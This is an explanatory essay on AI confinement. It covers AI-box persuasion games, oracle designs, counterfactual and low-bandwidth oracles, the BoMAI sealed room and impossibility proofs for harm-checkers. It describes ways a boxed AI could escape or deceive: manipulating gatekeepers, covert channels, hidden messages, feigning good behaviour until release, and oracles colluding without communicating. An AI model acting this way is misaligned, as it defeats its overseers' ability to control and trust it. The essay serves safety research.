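Hal Finney proposed interviewing the gatekeeper in public before each game. A transcript shows what moved the gatekeeper but may reveal little about how firmly they held their position at the start, which an interview could help show. An interview might also make a change of mind less likely, since a gatekeeper who has defended a position in public has more to lose by abandoning it. That would make the gatekeeper's situation more like that of an operator who must answer to an employer.

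Tuxedage's questionnaires were a modest step in this direction. He published his opponents' motives for playing and asked them for probabilities before and after each game. SoundLogic's estimate of the chance that a superhuman oracle would beat him rose from 30% to at least 99%. Two gatekeepers who won their games also raised their estimates. The anonymous one, who held out for five hours, went from 50% to more than 80%, and Alexei went from 99% to above 99.9%.

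These changes are hard to interpret. The person asking the questions was also the opponent, and Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid hundreds of dollars to play were persuading themselves that he had been good. His forecasts were also poor. He gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, before they changed the rules, and an 85% chance against the anonymous gatekeeper. He lost both games, which would have had only a 1.5% chance of happening if his estimates had been accurate.

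None of these gatekeepers thought that typing the words to release the AI would endanger anyone. Several of Datawitch's readers therefore dismissed the result, and two offered to be gatekeepers at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI party with more than a 9% chance of winning would profit from such a bet on average. Datawitch conceded that the stakes are lower in the game than in reality, but said the gatekeeper's task is also easier, because the gatekeeper faces a person for a couple of hours, while a real operator might face a superintelligence as a full-time job.

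The reply is fair but incomplete, because nobody knows how the two differences compare. People do things in a story that they would refuse to do in life, and putting money at stake only partly corrects for this. Both of Yudkowsky's low-stakes gatekeepers released him, while only one of the three high-stakes gatekeepers did. The money may explain this difference, but chance could too. If the stakes had no effect and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would still end in release three times in ten.

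How long a gatekeeper has to do the job may matter more than it seems. Suppose a careful gatekeeper has only a 1% chance of giving in during any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations is about 63%. A game of two hours, or even five, can't distinguish this gatekeeper from one who would never give in.

### Committees, delays and keys

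Real operators could also improve on the game's setup by using several gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's rules allowed only one, so his games don't show how a committee would do. Arepo proposed a group that could release the AI only by unanimous agreement and could talk to it only together. Its members would hold fiercely opposed beliefs about religion, morality and AI, so that an appeal to one member's convictions would put off another.

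If three members each had a 60% chance of giving in and decided independently, all three would give in only about 22% of the time. But they probably wouldn't decide independently, because they would all hear the same machine make the same case, and once two had changed their minds, they might help persuade the third. Arepo's mix of beliefs is an attempt to keep the members from all making the same mistake, which matters more than the number of people.

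On the Eclipse Phase forum, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's comparison with prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few talk their way out, because they face a system that checks decisions and can punish a disloyal guard. Another participant noted that prison therapists talk to inmates but don't hold the keys to their cells. An AI project could likewise let some people question the machine and give control of its network connections to others who never read its output. This seems a better precaution than looking for an unusually stubborn gatekeeper, and it takes little effort.

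Keeping the keys from the therapist protects against a machine that asks to be let out. Arenamontanus answered that an AI could still get free through a program somebody runs for it on a connected computer, or through advice that seems innocuous. He suggested sending the machine's answers to somebody other than the person asking the questions, so that another reader would at least have a chance to notice a problem. He also warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid, and that prisoners do sometimes escape.

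A real delay might help even more than a committee. Arepo complained that the game pressed gatekeepers to decide by the end of the session and did not let them answer "not yet". DanielLC correctly replied that they can keep refusing as long as they like. But if a gatekeeper takes a week to think, that week passes only in the story. SoundLogic had a change of heart, so the AI would apparently have stayed in the box if he had been required to confirm its release after a period of reflection away from Tuxedage. Tuxedage's approach depended partly on giving his opponent little time to think. An AI could raise the subject again the next day, but a waiting period would at least give the gatekeeper some time alone to consider its arguments.

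### Substitutes for a superintelligence

A person is a weak substitute for a superintelligence, but a reader commenting on *i attempted the ai box experiment again and won* pointed out that human players also have advantages a boxed machine might lack. Tuxedage, for example, researched SoundLogic before they met, whereas operators could keep a machine ignorant of its gatekeeper's identity, beliefs and troubles. Datawitch thought an AI would know its gatekeeper as well as Ra did, because it could read every private message the gatekeeper had ever sent. Both can be right, since the result depends on what the operators let the machine read. The human success rate is a reasonable minimum for a machine if operators don't restrict this access, but it may not be if they do.

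Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on humans standing in for AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is much better evidence about persuasion than any AI-box game, because the study tested AI systems directly and one of its measures was whether people gave up their own money. It also makes it harder to argue that a gatekeeper would face nothing more persuasive than a skilled human.

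A threefold advantage in persuading people to give does not establish how often gatekeepers would open a box, because its effect depends on the starting rate. If canvassers persuaded 10 people in 100 to give, a machine three times as effective would persuade 30. If skilled people could persuade one trained gatekeeper in 10,000, a machine with the same advantage would persuade three. There is also no reason to expect the ratio to be the same for both tasks. Many people are already willing to give to a good cause, while a gatekeeper has promised in advance to refuse one particular request and knows that the machine may be working towards it.

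A more direct test would have a language model play the AI against people who have publicly explained why nothing could persuade them and who stand to lose a lot of money. The organisers could register every game beforehand, publish the number of releases regardless of the result, and vary whether the gatekeeper had to wait a day or get a colleague's agreement before releasing the AI. Arenamontanus called for a proper, peer-reviewed study of the human game, though he thought that it would be hard to design and that people who already accepted the conclusion had little reason to spend time on it. The distress that Tuxedage and his opponents described would be another obstacle, because a university would have to approve an experiment in which one side tries to break down the other.

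A forewarned gatekeeper has a great advantage over a donor in knowing what to refuse, but loses it if the machine never asks for release. When Vinge's masters consider helpful advice, they are in much the same position as someone listening to a canvasser. The request is reasonable, agreeing seems harmless, and they have not promised to refuse. The donation result is therefore more relevant to Vinge's prisoner than to Yudkowsky's game.

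## Oracle and leakproof designs, 2010 to 2014

Players in the AI-box games took the box as given and did not need to decide how the hardware worked or what people would ask the machine once they had it. Between 2010 and 2014, philosophers and computer scientists worked on these details in journal papers and a book.

The designs can be compared using an example in which an operator asks a superintelligent machine for a drug that cures a fatal cancer. Chemists could make the drug, but it would act on so many processes in the body that nobody could predict its other effects. A clinical trial would show whether patients recover within a few years, but it would miss a harm that appears after ten years or one that nobody thought to measure.

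### Chalmers's simulated world

At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside a simulation. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills and no external input, and go slowly. A red pill, a term from the film *The Matrix*, is anything inside the simulation that lets its inhabitants leave. According to the report, Chalmers thought this was the safest route to superintelligence because people could control its effects.

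In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers developed the plan in more detail but with much less confidence. He replaced the rule against external input with advice to minimise input.

Under the plan, programmers build a virtual world and create the AI there. The AI can act freely in that world but cannot act directly on ours. The designers choose the simulation's laws so that no action inside it allows escape. People then watch the AI in many different environments and give it access to the real world only if they decide it is benign. In principle, AIs in the simulation could design more intelligent successors, up to superintelligence, before anybody made that decision.

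Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that is of any use or interest to people must affect them somehow. At the very least, they must be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation.

This alone does not show that the AI can get out, so Chalmers added a step about the people watching it. They would presumably have some way to give the AI more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body, because many of its benefits might depend on such access. An AI that could talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. A superintelligence could also work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's games in a footnote, but he did not think that the AI would need a conversation. If it had read human texts, it could learn enough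 about its observers to behave in ways that would make them release it.

The designers would therefore have to stop information getting in as well as out. They could not talk to the AI or tell it about people, and they would have to remove any quirks suggesting that somebody had designed its world. Chalmers thought a superintelligence might still find clues they had missed, or plan for the possibility that it had designers even without evidence. He concluded that if it wanted to escape, it would almost certainly succeed.

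Chalmers's argument is strong for a machine that has read human texts. A language model learns from human writing, so training one already breaks the rule on input. The argument is weaker for a machine that only suspects it has designers, since it would have to guess what they were like and what might persuade them. Chalmers did not describe a strategy that would work in that case. An obvious one is to behave well until someone releases it, which would also make the observations worthless as a test of whether the machine is benign.

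Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early AI, at or somewhat above human level. He expected at least an initial period in which people could study such systems without giving them control over our world, and thought this approach almost certainly safer than starting with robots. The main drawback is that simulating an entire physical world in detail would take a lot of computing power and be very slow. A less demanding method is to simulate simple physics and run the AI's mind as a separate process, much as video games do. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain there, and might conclude that its mind was not physical. It would also find it harder to improve itself, which Chalmers thought might not be a bad thing.

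He did object to switching off the simulated world, a common safeguard. If the AIs in it were conscious, he wrote, this would be a form of genocide, so people should slow the world down instead. If he was right, operators could not freely stop a machine and erase it, which is probably the easiest precaution they have.

Under Chalmers's rules, an operator cannot ask the AI for a cancer drug, because the request would tell it that people exist and fall ill. Researchers might try to pose the problem inside the simulation, with simulated patients. But a cure would work on human cells only if the simulated chemistry closely matched ours, and chemistry that accurate would reveal a great deal about people. Simpler physics would reveal less but produce drugs that suit only the simulated bodies. Researchers can therefore use the sealed simulation to study how an AI behaves, but not to obtain medicine.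 Chalmers suggested removing the barriers in stages once an AI had proved itself, starting with limited communication, so the operator would get the drug only after that process had begun.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responded to Chalmers with ideas from computer security. His paper *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) restated Lampson's confinement problem for AI. The task is to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside without approval from the authority in charge. The restriction covers both ordinary and covert channels, and an AI that gets around it has escaped.

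Under this definition, a program can escape without leaving its hardware. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gave the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code. But an AI that gives harmful advice through an approved terminal has not escaped, because the authority approved the exchange. Vinge's prisoner could therefore do its damage without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the authority also has to be careful about what it approves.

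Yampolskiy set out a scale of security levels for confining an AI. It runs from unrestricted communication, through conversation in ordinary language and then a limited choice of answers, to no communication. He also wanted only unintelligent programs, with no means of releasing the AI, to supervise, maintain and interact with it. That would leave no human gatekeeper to persuade, but the AI may find bugs in the programs, and the people who installed the programs can still replace them. A further suggestion was to encrypt important parts of the AI so that it could compute with them but not analyse them.

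He dismissed Yudkowsky's experiments as unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. The first criticism is fair, and Yudkowsky had described the results as anecdotal. The second does not fit the rules very well, since a gatekeeper could win by answering "No" to everything.

Yampolskiy worried that answers to open-ended questions leave room for manipulation. He proposed asking only safe questions, meaning questions that a person could answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, so the AI can hardly hide another message in it. If the answer is wrong, humanity still gets a cure, but about three years later. A group of experts could check beforehand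 that each question was safe.

Asking the AI could also slow progress, although Yampolskiy claimed it could only speed it up. Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses by coin toss finds it after either three years or six, an average of four and a half. A truthful AI reduces this to three years, but a hostile one can make it six, so the scientist could gain or lose eighteen months by asking.

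Asking the AI is more worthwhile when the list of drugs is longer. If only one of ten candidates works and each takes three years to test, finding it by testing in random order takes sixteen and a half years on average. A truthful answer would save thirteen and a half of those years. A false one would waste three years on a useless drug and leave nine candidates, which take another fifteen years on average. The total would be eighteen years, so a lie still adds only eighteen months. Following the AI's answer is therefore a very good bet even if the AI is quite likely to be hostile.

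It stays good only if the scientists ask once. If they asked again after every failure and always followed the advice, a hostile AI could make them test the right drug last, after thirty years. Twenty yes-or-no answers are also enough to pick one item from a list of about a million, so limiting each answer achieves little without limiting the number of questions. Even a one-bit answer can be a lie. Slides on containment from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, are therefore too generous when they summarise Yampolskiy's approach as asking a small number of multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room for hidden messages or tricks.

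The calculation also depends on tests that can tell a good drug from a bad one. The operator in the cancer case has no such test, and cannot request the recipe because no person could answer that question unaided. The nearest safe question is which of the chemists' own recipes to try first. If one of those recipes caused a fatal illness ten years later, a hostile AI that recognised this could deliberately recommend the one the chemists might have chosen only by chance. The trial would miss the problem.

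Yampolskiy thought that his protocol, if implemented correctly, would be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked. He still considered long-term confinement unlikely, and hoped only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. This seems a reasonable aim, although people cannot answer most of the questions worth asking a superintelligence.

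### Isolation, limited contact and motivation

Chalmers had briefly considered a machine that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step and might pose fewer risks under a responsible controller, but he expected people to build more autonomous systems eventually. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this sort of machine, called an oracle, at length and reviewed ways to restrict it to answering questions.

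Physical isolation cuts the oracle off from everything except the people who read its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper by Stuart Armstrong, warns that those people are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may simply become dependent on the oracle.

Limits on interaction are meant to reduce these dangers. Operators can restrict who talks to the oracle, what they may ask and how long a session lasts. They can also reset the oracle after every question. Resets do not remove the risk of dependence raised in the companion paper, because operators remember that earlier answers were excellent and may stop checking new ones.

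Operators can also undo the reset by accident. If the new drug made some patients ill, the operators would want to ask the oracle how to fix the drug, and would have to give it the old recipe and a report of what had happened. The oracle would then know what an earlier copy of itself had recommended and how people had reacted. A hostile oracle could write its recipes in a style that later copies would recognise. Operators could prevent this by never asking follow-up questions, but these make up most of drug development.

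The remaining safeguards concern the oracle's goals. Its builders might give it no goal except to answer accurately, so that it has no reason to leave. However, *Oracle AI*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, describes an argument that an oracle must select a few correct beliefs from a huge number of incorrect ones, which is already goal-directed optimisation. An oracle that pursued accuracy without limit might try to acquire more computers to improve its answers, or try to make the world easier to predict. The builders would have to rule out such behaviour in terms that a program could apply, and even "stay in the box" requires precise definitions of the box and of leaving it.

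The companion paper nevertheless describes oracles as strictly safer than general AIs. A simple argument for this is that a general AI with the same abilities and goals can also answer questions, so it can do everything the oracle can and more. The argument assumes that people treat the two machines alike. If operators trusted the oracle more because it was in a box, and acted on advice they would have refused from an unboxed machine, they could lose some of the benefit of boxing it.

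This design could give the operator a complete recipe for a cancer treatment, which Chalmers's sealed world and Yampolskiy's protocol could not. But physical confinement does not protect anyone from a harmful recipe, because chemists take it to a laboratory and follow it. Resetting the oracle does not help either, because giving one harmful recipe does not require a long plan. Whether the oracle answers honestly depends on its motives, which the operators would find much harder to inspect than its network connections.

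### Bostrom's classification

Two years after co-writing the oracle paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom placed boxing in a larger scheme in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished capability control, which limits what a machine can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Boxing is a form of capability control and has two parts. Physical containment includes measures like an air gap and a metal mesh that blocks radio signals. Informational containment restricts what passes through the remaining channels. Chalmers's rule against red pills is close to physical containment, and Yampolskiy's one-bit answers are a form of informational containment.

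Besides confinement, capability control includes giving the machine incentives to cooperate, such as rewards, and stunting it by limiting its hardware or its information. It also includes tripwires, which are tests that shut the machine down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. Motivation selection includes writing explicit rules, giving the machine modest aims, having it work out what people would want on reflection, and starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and then making it more intelligent.

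Several of these methods can be used together. Turchin (2021) later collected more than fifty confinement measures and arranged them in layers, as engineers do with safety systems in nuclear power plants. He judged that together they might hold a human-level AI but not a superintelligence. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, a metal mesh and a missing network cable both block electronic signals, but neither stops an AI from giving its operators a harmful recipe.

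Bostrom compared oracles with three other types of machine. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad, long-term aims. A tool is software that does a job without goals, as an ordinary program does. The table applies his comparison to the cancer drug.

| Type | What it does about the cancer | Can people box it? | A way it can go wrong |
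|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Supplies a recipe and leaves the decision to people | Yes, fully | The recipe contains a harm that nobody can detect |
| Genie | Makes the drug when told to, then stops | Only partly, because it has to act | It follows the words of the command and misses the intention |
| Sovereign | Sets about ending the disease without waiting for orders | No | Its aim is slightly wrong and nobody can correct it |
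| Tool | Searches for a molecule that meets a stated test | Depends on how it works | The molecule passes the test and kills the patient |

The oracle is the easiest of these to confine, and people can reject its recipe before anything happens. That helps much less if they cannot judge the recipe. They might use it on patients simply because they have nothing better, and then the main difference between the oracle and the genie is who operates the laboratory equipment. Bostrom suggested that a genie might preview what it was about to do, but this has the same weakness, since the operator would see only the consequences that the genie chose to include.

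Bostrom doubted that tools are safer just because they seem to have no goals. He argued that solving very hard problems takes a very powerful search, which may find solutions its designers never intended. For example, a search for molecules that stop cancer cells from dividing will find many poisons. A strong enough search might also make its own plans in order to succeed. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of this part of the book, replied that people already run general-purpose solvers and no agent emerges while they work. This is reassuring about present solvers, but Bostrom was concerned with far stronger ones. He even thought that giving a superintelligence an explicit structure of goals and plans could make it more predictable, because its designers would at least know where to look for them.

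Bostrom also doubted that an oracle would be much easier to build than a genie. A machine that could answer any question in ordinary language would need to understand what people mean by their words, so someone who could build it could probably also build a machine that understood what people intend by a command. This makes the two designs closer in engineering difficulty but not equally safe, because a machine can understand what its operator wants without being motivated to do it.

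Even an honest oracle in a perfect box can be dangerous, because it gives great power to whoever asks the questions. That person could ask for a poison as easily as a cure. The builders could design the oracle to refuse whenever it predicted a disastrous result, but they would then depend on its judgement about what counts as a disaster, which is the kind of dependence they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. A separate program could check every output for harm, but *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from computability theory that no such check can work in general.

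### Asking several oracles

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and for these it does not matter whether the oracle is honest. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but if an oracle offers 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them. Many mathematical proofs are also easy to check, because a simple program can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. Even a completely untrustworthy oracle could therefore be very useful in mathematics.

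Bostrom suggested comparing several oracles when people cannot check an answer. Their builders would give them different designs and different information, and would keep them from communicating. If they all gave the same answer, the operator would have more reason to believe it. Investigators question suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason, since people who make up their stories separately will probably contradict one another.

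Dishonest oracles can collude without exchanging a message, so separate rooms and cut cables do not prevent it. If three oracles each chose at random from 1,000 false answers, the chance that all three would choose the same one would be one in a million. But they have no reason to choose at random. If each oracle expects that there are others like it, all three can pick the false answer that is easiest to guess, such as the shortest one or the first in alphabetical order. Two people who lose each other in a strange city do something similar when they both go to the main railway station.

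Using different designs makes it harder for the oracles to collude, but it helps less if they share a goal. Oracles whose goals otherwise differ may all prefer to be out of the box. It would be better if each oracle gained something by exposing the others. The operator would then have to be sure that no oracle expected to gain more from getting out, which again depends on knowing their motives.

The cancer drug presents another difficulty because there may be thousands of good recipes. Three honest oracles would probably give three different answers, and the operator would learn nothing from the disagreement. The operator could instead get a recipe from one oracle and ask the other two whether it is safe, but they could then only answer yes or no. If both are hostile and want people to take the drug, they will both say yes without needing to guess each other's answer.

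The plan conflicts with Yampolskiy's advice to keep answers narrow. A one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message, but two deceptive oracles can easily give the same one. If the operator also asks for explanations, the oracles will find it harder to deceive consistently, and chemists may notice an error. But the operator then has to read several pages written by machines that may be trying to manipulate the reader.

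### Paying for safety with usefulness

None of these proposals gives the operator the drug recipe while keeping the protection of the box. A drug that works in ways nobody understands can also do harm in ways nobody understands, and stronger confinement or shorter outputs do not change this. People can refuse the recipe, wait until they understand it, or trust the machine. Each choice is sensible in some circumstances, but only trusting the machine gets the drug to a dying patient immediately.

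The trade-off is much less severe for other uses. An operator can check proofs, and one choosing between known drugs risks only a modest delay if the drugs can be tested. Researchers who want to learn about the machine itself, as Chalmers did, do not need it to produce anything useful outside, and they can end a test before anybody acts on its advice. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) later took this narrower view of containers, as software that lets researchers study an intelligent program with some protection against leaks and attacks from inside.

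How much confinement people will accept also depends on what they think they are confining. The MIRI slides describe three degrees of containment. Heavy containment is for people who require a provable guarantee, and medium containment is for those who will accept large but reasonable burdens while they test a general AI. Light containment is for developers who do not yet have such a system and will use the containment software as long as it does not get in their way. It is hard for this last group to know when to move up a level, since by then they may have customers who rely on access that a stronger box would remove.

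## Formal results on confinement, 2016 to 2019

An oracle has a reason to manipulate its readers only if their reaction can bring it something it values. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the 2012 paper on oracles, and Xavier O'Rourke used this observation to design two oracles in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). For the worst case, they assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that acts only to maximise a numerical reward and can give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle always gives such an answer.

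### The counterfactual oracle

Operators could remove the motive by switching the oracle off before anybody reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a good answer. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by being rewarded only for answers that nobody sees. With a small probability e, an automatic system stores the answer unread, waits for the event in question, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

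The oracle's reward is R = I × S, where S is its score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle must get the highest average score by giving its honest expectation. One score that works is a fixed number of points minus the square of the error.

Suppose an investor asks an oracle what a share will cost in three months. The price will be $100 if nobody reads the forecast. If people read it, the price will be 70% of that $100 plus 60% of the forecast, which is the rule Armstrong and O'Rourke used for company profits in a small experiment. An honest forecast of $100 would then raise the price to $130 and turn out wrong, while a forecast of $175 would raise it to exactly $175. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore forecast $175, raising the price by $75 to make its forecast correct.

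The counterfactual oracle has no such reason. The table shows its reward if the score is 100 points minus the squared error in dollars.

| Forecast | Reward if hidden (1% of cases) | Reward if read (99% of cases) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $105 | 75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $175 | −5,525 | 0 | −55.25 |

The best answer is $100. Readers can react only in the 99% of cases where the reward is already fixed at zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them, even if they release it. But the rule does not reduce the reward for manipulation. If the oracle could attach a paragraph of advice that the scoring system ignored, harmful advice would leave the average reward at 1.00. The operators should therefore accept only the number.

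Hiding some answers has drawbacks. An investor who asks one question on each of 250 trading days a year will get no answer on two or three of them. Putting the same question to a second oracle would defeat the design, because the first might predict this and base its forecast on a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so 500 scored examples take about 50,000 questions. Reducing e to 0.001 would hide only one answer in a thousand, but the same training would take half a million questions.

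Even a fully trained oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on the forecasts that were hidden, but not on those that were published. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6.

That is inconvenient for an investor but can be useful to somebody who wants a warning. If an official asks how many people will drown in next month's floods, the oracle gives the number who will drown if it stays silent, which is what the official needs to know before ordering an evacuation. Hiding answers does much more harm here, because one flood in a hundred arrives without the oracle's warning.

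The design could also help with part of the cancer problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will usefully predict whether a treatment works only if people test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Chemists can do this with their own candidate drugs, and can delay scoring for ten years to catch late harms. They cannot do it with a drug recipe that the oracle invents, because they cannot read the recipe when the answer is hidden. An automated laboratory could make and test the drug, but then a hidden answer would affect the outside world before the oracle received its reward.

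### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second design lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a fixed list. A choice among N answers carries log₂ N bits, so a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. A team can read 1,000 answers in advance and remove any that might lead to the oracle's release, which it could never do for every possible page of text. This oracle would still escape if it could, so the design is safe only if none of the remaining answers would help it escape, however short the list is.

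Yampolskiy had already proposed limiting an oracle to very short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke added the condition that the oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also tried to maximize later rewards could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 possible messages, so the operators need to check only 64, but the messages combine into 1,024 pairs that nobody has checked. If the operators can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second, the plan is safe. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and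 both can gain from the result.

The low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own forecasts come true, because people read its answers. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and prove it right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it.

They also found a way to ask an oracle questions whose answers are hard to score. A foundation could ask which of its proposed research projects is most likely to succeed, then fund that project and another picked at random. It would reward the oracle according to how much better the chosen project did, even if that judgement was entirely subjective. The experiment would be sensible with human advisers too, although a single random project is a noisy standard of comparison.

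Both designs assume that the box has no other exit and that the oracle cannot tamper with its reward. The counterfactual oracle also needs a lottery that it cannot influence, and answers that stay hidden until the scoring is over. Armstrong and O'Rourke's most demanding assumption is that the oracle cares only about maximising its reward for the current question. If training produced an oracle that also wanted to be free for some other reason, the zero in the table would not deter it from manipulating readers. The low-bandwidth design would still offer some protection, because the oracle would have to choose from the list whatever its motives.

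### Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's sealed room

An operator working on a hard problem often wants a conversation, with questions, objections and revised drafts. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent for such conversations, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). "Myopic" means that the agent acts only to maximise its reward for the current episode, the paper's term for a session.

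The operator sits with the computer in a sealed room with one door. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and sets all remaining rewards to zero before the door opens. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.

During the episode, the agent cannot affect the outside world. It could persuade the operator to do something after leaving, but by then it has received all the rewards it is designed to maximize. Power outside the room therefore cannot increase BoMAI's reward, and neither can an open door, which wins the AI-box game for the AI party. Unlike Lampson's confined programs, BoMAI remembers all its earlier episodes, and its safety depends on its not trying to increase rewards in later ones.

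An agent must also believe that outside power is useless, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works from experience. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into having the memory altered later.

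Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each theory's initial weight includes a factor of β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the theory needs. Ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024 if β is 0.5, and by ten billion if β is 0.1. A theory in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world must model both that world and the room, so it should need more cells.

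Under the safety theorem, the agent eventually plans only with harmless theories, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough β. A theory is harmless if, in it, the agent's actions during an episode cannot affect that episode's rewards through the outside world.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results. The mentor takes over less and less often. A second theorem shows that the agent's expected reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the agent would do vastly better than people because it draws every possible conclusion from its data.

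The ability theorem holds only if the theories the agent considers include the true description of the world and of the mentor. The agent therefore cannot be built as specified, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The safety theorem requires that accurate but dangerous theories always need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an intuitive argument for this and some indirect evidence from game-playing programs, which used more memory in larger environments. The room must also be sealed and the computer free of tampering.

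The theorem does not specify the episode after which the agent is safe. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues can only argue informally that the agent would learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, particularly since the mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door in the first few episodes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory (2021)*, a later paper on the same agent, keeps the room and the door, and again claims only that the agent is probably safe in the long run.

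The agent also has a reason to be convincing even when it is wrong, because it gets its reward before anyone tries its advice. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as dangerous, because operators who discover a faulty answer can go back better informed and ask for the strongest argument against the next one. This works well for a mathematical proof or a research plan, but if a cancer drug harms patients after ten years, the correction comes too late for the first group. BoMAI would not be trying to hurt them, but its reward would give it no reason to avoid doing so unless the operator could spot the danger while still in the room. Rewarding the agent before anyone leaves removes its motive to influence the outside world, but also prevents the reward from reflecting what happens there. A counterfactual oracle asked about the same drug would receive a score based on what happened to the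 patients.

### Why no test can detect every harmful program

Someone still has to decide which of a confined machine's answers or programs people should use. A program that could reliably detect harm would make this much easier. In a 2016 preprint, later published in a journal, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no such program can work in every case. Their five-step proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that no general procedure can solve it.

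1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. It takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. T harms nobody while it runs in isolation. The new program is therefore harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
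4. Run Harm on the new program. The result reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program checks the even numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. It is safe only if the conjecture is true, so nobody knows whether it is safe. He ran it past two million and it found no exception, but this does not show that it never will.

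The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it establishes less than the title states. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a room filled with concrete does not meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or safe, but not one that sometimes refuses a safe program.

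It also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that stores a number, returns it and stops clearly will not open a network connection. Pérez-Acle describes systems already in use that rely on this. One is a verifier in an operating system's core, which runs an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. Another, called proof-carrying code, requires each program to arrive with a proof that a simple checker can confirm. If a hostile machine wrote a program too complicated for the verifier to analyse, the verifier would refuse to run it.

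Pérez-Acle used small artificial machines to measure how often a strict safety rule rejects safe ones. His simplest rule rejected any machine whose description contained the forbidden action, even if the machine could never perform it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated verifier would accept more safe machines, but for programs of unlimited complexity, no verifier can accept every safe program without also accepting some unsafe ones.

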